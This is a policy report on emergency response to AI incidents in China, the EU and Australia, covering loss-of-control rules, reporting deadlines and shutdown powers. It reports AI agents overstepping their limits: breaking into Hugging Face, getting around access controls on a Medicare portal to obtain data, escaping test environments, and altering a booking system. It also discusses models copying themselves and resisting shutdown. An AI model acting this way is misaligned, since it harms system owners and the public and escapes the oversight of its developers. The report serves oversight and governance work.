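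The closest thing to a response plan is a set of guidelines for companies, issued in September 2025 by TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including data leaks, cyberattacks and breaches of content rules. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, describes four levels of severity. The top level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the next includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Under the guidelines, companies should set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models in real time, report significant incidents to regulators and be ready to suspend a service.

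A company that followed this advice would be better prepared for many AI failures. However, Concordia AI found no reference to loss of control in the guidelines and only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks. The guidelines are also written for companies that provide AI services, so it is unclear whether they would apply to a prototype in internal testing, like the one mainly responsible for the July breach.

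### How an AI incident would move through the system

An AI incident serious enough to count as an emergency would fall under the Emergency Response Law, which legislators revised in June 2024. The law mentions AI only as a tool for responders, but its general rules would probably apply. It divides emergency work into four phases. The right-hand column below is inferred from those general rules.

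| Phase | General rule | Likely use in an AI incident (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Every organisation must regularly look for hazards and report possible emergencies as regulations require | A developer reports that its agents have escaped a test environment |
| Monitoring and early warning | Governments collect signs of danger and issue warnings at four levels, from blue to red | Officials tell data centres what traces to look for |
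| Response and rescue | The government in charge can restrict equipment, halt business and requisition property | Officials order a data centre to switch off the agents |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Governments restore services and find out the cause | Investigators examine the developer's records |

The law grades accidents, natural disasters and public health events on four levels, from general to especially major. Under the national plan, counties normally command the response to general events, and cities command the response to events one grade higher. Provinces command the response to events in the two highest grades. The central government supports or takes over from a province that cannot cope, and it can set up a national command body.

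Suppose that agents from a laboratory in Shanghai broke into the systems of a company in Hangzhou, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If officials treated this as an accident, the Hangzhou company would have to contain the damage and report it to the local government. The CAC, which handles network security incidents, would probably coordinate the response. If officials suspected a criminal, the Ministry of Public Security might lead instead, so an unclear motive could cause as much trouble in China as in the United States. Shanghai and Hangzhou are also in different provincial-level jurisdictions, so the two governments would have to share command or hand it to the State Council. Assigning command by territory works better for floods than for software that can move between data centres in seconds.

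Two rules in the plan could save time. Officials must immediately report anything that might become a major emergency, whatever its current grade, and must decisively raise the response level for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous. European officials in the 2026 exercises lost time debating whether they had a national crisis, and these rules push Chinese officials to act before settling that question.

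It is less clear when an AI incident becomes an emergency. Under the law, an event must cause, or be able to cause, serious social harm to qualify. The July breach exposed credentials, internal data and some private code, so Chinese officials might have treated a similar case as an ordinary cyber incident. The warning signs of May and June are harder to classify. The law requires any organisation that notices abnormal signs of a possible emergency to report them immediately, but a company that saw no need to stop its test might not have recognised them as such.

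Chinese officials would have more legal power than their British or American counterparts once they decided to act. After an accident, the law lets the government in charge ban or restrict the use of equipment and halt business activities that could make the harm worse. The plan allows officials to suspend business even at the warning stage. Read naturally, both the law and the plan would cover a data centre. A company that fails to prevent a serious event, or to organise rescue work afterwards, can face closure, loss of its licence and a fine of up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000).

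Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a senior Chinese legal scholar has called for the central government to have authority to pause the development and deployment of AI systems that pose existential risks. The scholar evidently considers the general emergency power insufficient, perhaps because it is clearest after an accident has happened.

### Loss of control and the force of the rules

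Of China's official documents, the AI Safety Governance Framework describes loss of control most fully. TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, published it in September 2024 and updated it a year later. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the CAC guided the project, which drew on many of the country's leading AI experts.

The first version said nobody could rule out that future AI systems would acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and seek power, according to a Reuters report carried by Mint. The update added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to the danger of AI "breaking loose" and threatening humanity. Zhang and colleagues note that the framework also covers the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the misuse of open-source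 models.

This is much more direct than the language in Britain's risk register. But the framework is guidance, and a developer that ignores it breaks no law. The documents that do bind developers say little about loss of control:

| Document | Force | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding on services offered to the public | Concerned mainly with content, discrimination, rights and reliability |
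| Emergency Response Law (revised 2024) | Binding | None |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Instruction to officials | None by name; "AI security" is on the monitoring list |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI (2025) | Recommended standard | Not among its main risk areas |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI (2025) | Guidance | None |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law (2025) | In a binding law, but adds no duties for developers | None |
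| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025) | Guidance | A named risk and a governing principle |

The Interim Measures require providers to register models that could influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment before release. One condition is that a model upholds "core socialist values". According to Zhang and colleagues, a February 2024 draft of the basic security requirements went beyond the content rules and told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as AI copying itself, writing malicious code or helping to make biological weapons. They present the draft as a precedent for future rules.

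Guidance in China can later become a mandatory standard, so the framework may matter more in a few years. In January 2025 TC260 proposed a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone was working on it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). A general AI law would be a firmer basis, but the legislative plans for 2025 kept one on the agenda without giving it priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. By September 2026 Beijing had signalled plans for broader legislation.

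### A proposal to add frontier safety policies

Zhang and colleagues published their paper in November 2025 and presented a revised version at a conference the following June. They argue that China has the outline of an emergency system for AI but lacks the technical detail, and they suggest filling the gap with frontier safety policies. Under such a policy, a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards if its model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

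Their main proposal is to use the existing registration system. A developer would have to adopt a frontier safety policy and pass tests for catastrophic risks before regulators registered its model. The policy would have to set several thresholds above the model's present abilities, so that the company would decide how to respond before its model reached them. Regulators could use tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, has already developed.

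The paper also suggests measures for each of the four phases. Developers and the authorities would set up dedicated channels for disclosing incidents. Cloud companies would watch their machines for AI systems copying themselves and cut off the hardware if they found any. After an incident, investigators would look for causes without assigning blame, and staff would regularly rehearse past incidents and near misses.

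Zhang and colleagues mostly identify gaps between promises and practice. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, but a survey by Concordia AI found that only three of 13 developers had published results of risk evaluations. Three Chinese companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so. In all, eight of the 20 signatories, including Western companies, had failed to keep this promise.

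The proposal would be an improvement, but it is mainly about prevention. The paper compares its approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and says that response and recovery need further work. Because the policies would be tied to registration, they would also miss models that never leave internal testing, like OpenAI's prototype. Companies can also weaken policies they write themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, which Zhang and colleagues cite as a reason to make the requirements binding.

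### AI agents and official warnings in 2026

Chinese regulators faced an early test at the start of 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. CNCERT warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Zhang and colleagues describe how central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. The authorities showed that they could act fast against a popular AI product, at least within organisations the state controls. But OpenClaw did not hide or resist, so the episode is weaker evidence of how they would handle an agent that did.

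In May the CAC issued guidelines on AI agents in general. Under the guidelines, Mint reports, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, and users should keep the final say over what an agent does. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, which brings that risk closer to everyday regulation than the governance framework did. Their practical effect will depend on what happens to companies that don't follow them.

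President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control". At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, he had already asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Chinese officials take such statements as direction, so further rules are probably more likely, but neither statement gave a particular agency the job of stopping a runaway system.

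In September, the State Security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. Chinese models can pose risks too. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Mint.

Many leading Chinese models, unlike most American ones, are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. This has advantages in an emergency. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July breach after more restricted American models proved less useful. But a developer cannot switch off copies that other people are running, and an order from Beijing would not bind people running copies abroad.

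### The channel with Washington

An AI incident could easily spread between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and each might suspect the other of an attack. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted to talk about lifting export controls on advanced chips.

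Xi and Trump agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. After the two leaders met again in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

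Experts on both sides have favoured modest aims. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends exchanging technical practices on shared dangers and leaving out export controls and access to American models. It also recommends that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts, to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks. In a collection of Chinese views by Concordia AI, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed that the two countries exchange information on incident reporting and on how they test models. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) suggests a standing forum modelled on the one in which the two militaries discuss safety at sea, and argues that such forums last when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow.

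A channel could be very valuable on the first night of an incident if the people on each end can recognise a dangerous model and are allowed to discuss it. Suspicion would also be a serious obstacle. If American officials reported that an American model had copied itself onto Chinese servers by accident, Chinese officials who had read Chen's article might not believe them.

### What the documents cannot show

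The government has published only what it calls the main contents of the emergency plan, and more specialised plans contain the detailed triggers for a national response. The plan requires regular exercises and provides for penalties if officials neglect them, but these provisions do not show that anyone has rehearsed an AI incident or that a county government would understand a report about one. China's preparations may be better or considerably worse than its public documents suggest.

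State control of information makes this harder to judge and would also affect the response. China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (2024) stresses that the revised law requires governments to disclose information promptly and bans concealment. The law also protects the identity of people who complain that officials are neglecting their duties. But it punishes spreading false information about an emergency and lets local governments manage news coverage once they have issued a warning.

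Central control could help in a fast-moving AI incident, because officials could send one message through every broadcaster and phone network and quickly remove fake instructions spread by an AI system. But officials can also use these powers to silence the first person to notice a problem. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the illness that turned out to be COVID-19. An engineer who suspects that a model has escaped will rarely be certain, and may hesitate to warn others if a mistaken warning could count as a rumour. Local leaders also have a reason to play down an incident, because they can be legally responsible for failing to prevent it.

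### If the unreleased model turned up in China

The engineer who found an unknown model on a rented Chinese computer would have a clearer duty to report it than one in Britain or the United States. The law requires individuals as well as organisations to report, and the engineer could go to the local government, the responsible department or a designated specialist body. Regulators would still find it difficult to recognise the model. They see Chinese models when developers register them for public use, so they might never have seen this one. If it was American, they would probably need the US government's help.

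The CAC would most likely take charge, by analogy with network security incidents. The police could claim the case if a thief had put the model there, and the Ministry of State Security would surely take an interest if the model came from an American company. The central leadership could end a dispute quickly by setting up a national command body, but someone would first have to bring the problem to the leadership on a Friday night.

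Officials would have a good legal basis for ordering the cloud company to switch off the machines, either in response to an accident or as a precaution after a warning. Most companies would obey without asking which legal provision applied. Officials could not shut down copies on foreign computers, and the channel with Washington would help only with copies in the United States.

The authorities would normally have to hold a press conference within 24 hours, and in a national emergency the Party's publicity department could help decide what to release. The public might get clear instructions sooner than in either of the other countries, but it is much less certain that they would also learn that nobody yet knew where the model had come from.

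## The European Union: legal powers over the makers of AI models

The European Union's AI Act, a law of 2024, places safety duties on the makers of the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties with fines. The Commission has much less power over the computers a model runs on, and most emergency powers in Europe belong to the 27 member states. The arrangement in China is roughly the opposite, since officials there could probably order a data centre to switch off, but few binding rules cover how developers should guard against loss of control.

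### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act sets basic duties for every "general-purpose" model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, and stricter duties for those with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one specific to the most capable models that could seriously harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as it spreads through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces some of the criteria, which include the training data and the number of users. This power is useful because developers keep finding ways to make models more capable with less computing.

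According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the maker of a model with systemic risk must:

- test it by recognised methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies;
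- protect the model and the machines that hold it against cyberattack.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which includes the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies that prefer their own methods have to convince the Commission that these are adequate. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission's list of systemic risks includes loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Neither Britain's risk register nor China's binding rules for developers identify loss of control as clearly.

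### How quickly a company must report

The Code replaces "undue delay" with fixed deadlines. The time runs from the moment the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Harm linked to the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape or theft of model weights | 5 days |
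| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the rules, after the first report the company must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events and its root cause. Companies must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and databases, and give users and outsiders a way to report them.

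OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so the five-day rule would have given it until 25 July to report the breach. It reported sooner than that. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Brussels about their incidents before the public knew, according to a Commission official quoted in a Reuters report carried by Euronext. OpenAI had needed a week to trace the attack to its own agents, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that time.

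Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the same problem in November. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had been sending reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. Companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, so better monitoring inside the companies would probably help more than shorter deadlines.

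A company may also hesitate to report if the regulator could use the report against it. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this principle will hold in practice. The first test has begun, because the two companies that briefed the Commission in July may now face formal proceedings.

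### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's main powers over these companies are to demand documents and information, evaluate their models, ask them to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them. Full enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land.

Unlike Britain, the EU has the legal power to evaluate AI models. But in May 2026, only Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos directly, while European regulators depended on companies to volunteer access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic then chose to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Since August the Commission has been able to fine a company that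 refuses access. Detailed rules on access and the choice of independent experts took effect on 10 August. The law firm CMS noted that the draft rules let the Commission ask for source code, model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model.

Using such access takes skilled staff. In June the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. Most people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

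The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. According to the Commission's *Article 101*, the company must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the Commission must present preliminary findings and hear the company's defence before it decides. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The fine comes long after the emergency, but a penalty of this size gives a large developer a much stronger reason to prepare than California's $1 million per violation.

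### The first requests and the research exemption

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending AI companies requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

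One set of requests went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Each document was titled "Simple request for information", but a company that ignores one can be fined.

In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the earlier questions. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions about their incidents, including how many there had been and which had affected Europe. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

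The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the answers.

Any case would have to address the Act's exemption for research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reported that nobody was sure how it applied when a model escaped from a test meant to be contained.

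The companies could argue that their incidents happened during research. The Commission could answer that the duty to assess systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development. The outcome may also differ between OpenAI's two models, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market and OpenAI had duties towards it, whereas the unreleased prototype fits the exemption better. If the Commission lost on this point, the Act would not cover the phase in which the most serious known incident occurred.

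### From regulation to emergency response

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It sets no waiting period, and a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand is optional, so a cooperative company could comply the same day. A company that refused would face a fine, but its model might stay on sale while the Commission went through the steps required to impose one.

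The only evidence of how fast the Commission works is its inquiry into the summer's incidents, where the latest round of questions and answers took 18 days. Officials would presumably move faster during an attack, but the Act does not set up a fast procedure for attacks.

Restricting a model's sale would keep European customers from using it but would not stop it from running elsewhere. Agents running on an American server could still attack a European hospital. The Commission has power over the company that makes the model, but no direct authority over a data centre that hosts a copy.

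The national cyber agency and the police would handle most of the response to an attack inside a member state. National authorities also enforce the AI Act for most AI systems, while the AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models. This division works for product rules but could cause confusion in a crisis, because the people with emergency powers would be in the national capital, away from the people in Brussels with technical knowledge of the model.

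The EU has two systems for helping a country that cannot cope with a crisis alone. Through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, member states send each other rescue teams and supplies. For the mechanism's purposes, a disaster is legally defined as any situation with a severe impact on people, the environment or property. A network called EU-CyCLONe connects the national authorities for cyber crises when an incident exceeds one country's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two countries.

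Neither definition mentions AI, but both depend on an incident's consequences, so an AI incident that did enough damage would qualify. They don't specify who would judge how dangerous a model was or when the national authorities should call in the AI Office. In November the AI Office briefed an advisory forum on an Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI, which would be a natural place to settle both questions.

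### Too heavy or too weak

Companies have complained about the burden since before the rules took effect. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The same month, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations.

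The EU has made some concessions. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models.

The complaint about cost is fairly weak for those makers, because the systemic-risk duties fall on the few companies that can afford to train such models. A business that adapts someone else's model takes on a maker's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, as the dispute over research shows.

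Other critics consider enforcement too weak. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the research groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain noted that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example about test results and computing use, and to impose fines and removal from the market if necessary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament joined them.

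In the Commission's defence, its powers were only four months old in early December, and a hasty case might fail in court. A case could also worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. These risks may explain some of the caution, but they are a poor reason to leave the evaluation power unused. An information request yields only the company's own account, and testing the model could show whether that account is right.

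### An unreleased model in Dublin

If the engineer who finds the unknown model works at a data centre outside Dublin, EU law may require the company to report it. Cloud providers must warn their national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant cyber incident, but a false account that has not yet harmed anyone might not count as one. The engineer could also use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, though it is meant for reporting breaches of the Act, not emergencies. The Office would probably need the developer's help to identify the model.

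Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre would most likely take charge, with the police involved if a thief seemed to be responsible. If copies appeared in Frankfurt and Paris, EU-CyCLONe, which coordinates national authorities but cannot give them orders, could help the Irish, German and French governments share information.

The Commission could not order the Irish cloud company to switch off the machine. It could press the developer to act, but there would be no product to withdraw from the market. If the cloud company refused to switch off the machine, Irish officials would have to find a basis in national law for forcing it to, perhaps through a criminal investigation and a court order.

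Each affected government, including Ireland's, would decide what to tell people in its own country. Virkkunen could speak for the Commission. European governments would need to agree on a message before any of them made an announcement, or they could cause the same confusion as the American encryption warnings.

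## Australia: the breach of a Medicare portal by an AI agent

In June 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. This may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The damage was small, but the government of Australia, which has no developer of frontier models, did not know about the breach until OpenAI sent an email in September.

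### What the agent reached

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but when it could not get some of the data, it got around the restrictions on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. This portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare. Researchers normally use the portal for aggregated data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

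OpenAI says the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics and wrote files to the server, but did not reach patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the agent did not seem to have reached personal information. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI's statements about credentials are a reason for some caution about these assurances. In its email of 10 September, the company told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any. Its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), came with a fuller account that, according to IT-Online, listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. The review may have found more by then, but an agency that believes its passwords are safe has less reason to change them quickly.

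The government's first account of the agents' activity at three other public bodies was also too reassuring. Marles called that activity "entirely normal". OpenAI later said that agents had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and had obtained configuration data from the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and a health reporting system in Victoria. OpenAI could not say whether all of the Victorian material should have been accessible.

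Most of this account comes from OpenAI's review of its own records. The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, is helping with a forensic investigation, but the government has not released the full report of its own review, so outsiders cannot check what the credentials would have given access to or whether anyone used them.

### Eighty-four days

The usual figure for the delay is 84 days, as in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). It runs from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. In Australian time the delay was just under 83 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the sequence from documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November:

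| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the weakness is real | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm it; Services Australia tells the Signals Directorate | 88 |
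| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute know | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

For almost two-thirds of the time between the Medicare portal breach and the email, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found out only because the Hugging Face breach led it to review earlier runs. It then took 29 days to send the email, a delay that is harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He added that the company had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and may find more incidents.

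The Australian government was slow as well. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia has a cyber operations centre that works around the clock, yet the email waited almost 36 hours, and then a weekend passed before anyone began to test its claims. The national cyber coordinator heard about the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

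### Three reporting deadlines

Other governments have written deadlines that might have brought the news sooner. Here is how California's law, the EU's code for AI developers and the British bill would have applied, taking 12 August as the day OpenAI discovered the breach and assuming that each rule was in force:

| Rule | Who reports | Start of the period | Report due | Would it cover this breach? |
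|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: 15 days | Developer | 12 August | 27 August | Almost certainly not, since nobody was hurt and the agent was in a test |
| EU: 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Developer | 12 August | 17 August | Doubtful, since OpenAI had not released the model |
| Britain: 24 hours | Operator of the attacked service | 11 September at the earliest | 12 September | No, since the bill leaves out government services |

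California's 24-hour deadline, which is for imminent danger to people, would not have applied either. The EU rule comes closest. If it applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach 24 days earlier than it did. That would depend on how serious the breach was and on the exemption for research, which lawyers already dispute in the Hugging Face case. The British rule would have required Services Australia to report the breach, but the agency could not have done so because it had not noticed the break-in.

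None of these reports would have gone to the Australian government. Officials in California or Brussels would have had to decide whether to inform it. As with the Hugging Face breach, a reporting deadline would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to discover the incident, which was 54 days in this case. To shorten that time, the law would have to require developers to monitor their agents during training.

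### A cyber plan or an AI plan

Australia already had a national crisis framework that names a lead minister for each kind of hazard. The cybersecurity minister leads on cyber incidents, and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates the response under a national plan. Operators of certain critical infrastructure must report cyber incidents, as CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* notes. Australia also had a new AI Safety Institute inside the industry department, which released its first publication in August, a commissioned study of the risks when AI agents interact, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

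The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had already drawn attention to a small example of the problem on 11 August. An AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user by altering the booking system, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. By one account, OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach also on 11 August.

The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 placed AI incidents within the existing crisis framework. Two months later, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argued in The Strategist that this was not enough, in an article that Open Forum reprinted as *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. The framework defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that teaches someone to make a biological weapon affects none of these. The harm from a model that copies itself and resists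 shutdown comes from its own behaviour, and it may not have compromised anyone else's system. If officials treated such cases as cyber incidents, the wrong minister might lead the response and the wrong experts might be consulted.

Grundy and Sadler want AI to be a separate category in the framework, with its own crisis plan. The plan would put AI developers and data centre operators in contact with emergency officials before a crisis. It would also establish in advance who can restrict access to a model, roll back a service or isolate a system, and how doing so would affect essential services that use AI. The government would rehearse the plan in its national exercises and prepare lines of communication abroad, especially to the United States.

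The opposing view is that sound cybersecurity works against any attacker. In May 2026, Home Affairs told agencies to fix long-neglected security basics and said they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected (iTnews, *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). Marles said in November that the review of the Medicare breach had found "really good cybersecurity protections in place". An extra plan might also cause arguments over which plan applied.

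The Medicare breach gives each side some support. An agent read files it should not have seen, which is an ordinary breach of confidentiality, and it entered through a dated system that needed replacing anyway. Existing cyber procedures could deal with that. But under those procedures, staff treated the email as a tip about a software weakness, which they first had to confirm. An AI plan could have required someone to ask OpenAI that day whether the agent was still running and what else it had accessed, and could have given OpenAI a telephone number to call. Adding these contacts and questions to the existing cyber plan would take very little effort. The case for the more ambitious parts of the proposal depends on dangers that the Medicare breach did not involve.

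### What the government has proposed since

In July, before the breach became public, Albanese announced an Office of AI in his department and national standards for AI, with legislation expected in early 2027. He warned against leaving the nation's security to "foreign monopolies", according to Information Age's *govt to introduce ai data centre laws in policy pivot*. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia’s AI complacency* criticised his speech for leaving out the urgent threat to cybersecurity.

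On 10 November the government announced that the legislation would also contain binding safety duties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a new regulator with significant penalties at its disposal. Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
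- identify and manage serious risks;
- let independent experts evaluate their models;
- notify the government of incidents "rapidly";
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- follow the rules as they change.

These duties are broader than those Britain has proposed, and the first would apply during training, when the Medicare breach happened. But there is no draft law yet. The government has not defined a frontier AI company or a notifiable incident, and "rapidly" could mean a day or a month. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents will come from.

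The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including that it consider deadlines for reporting AI systems that misbehave and look at protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. Officials will also consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" harm by a model, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports. The threat of prosecution could discourage companies from reporting unless the protections were clear before the offence took effect. Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

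### Relying on foreign companies

Australia has some influence over OpenAI, which sells its products there and is involved in building a huge data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A law that applied to companies operating in Australia would give such a company a reason to report. It would have little effect on a developer with no business in the country, even though that developer's agents could reach Australian websites just as easily.

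Australia could also learn of incidents from the United States, which is building a system for American developers to report them. An agreement to pass on those that affect Australia would be useful, but it would still depend on American goodwill, as Britain found when its AI Security Institute temporarily lost access to American models this autumn. Australia's institute is younger and has less to offer the United States in return.

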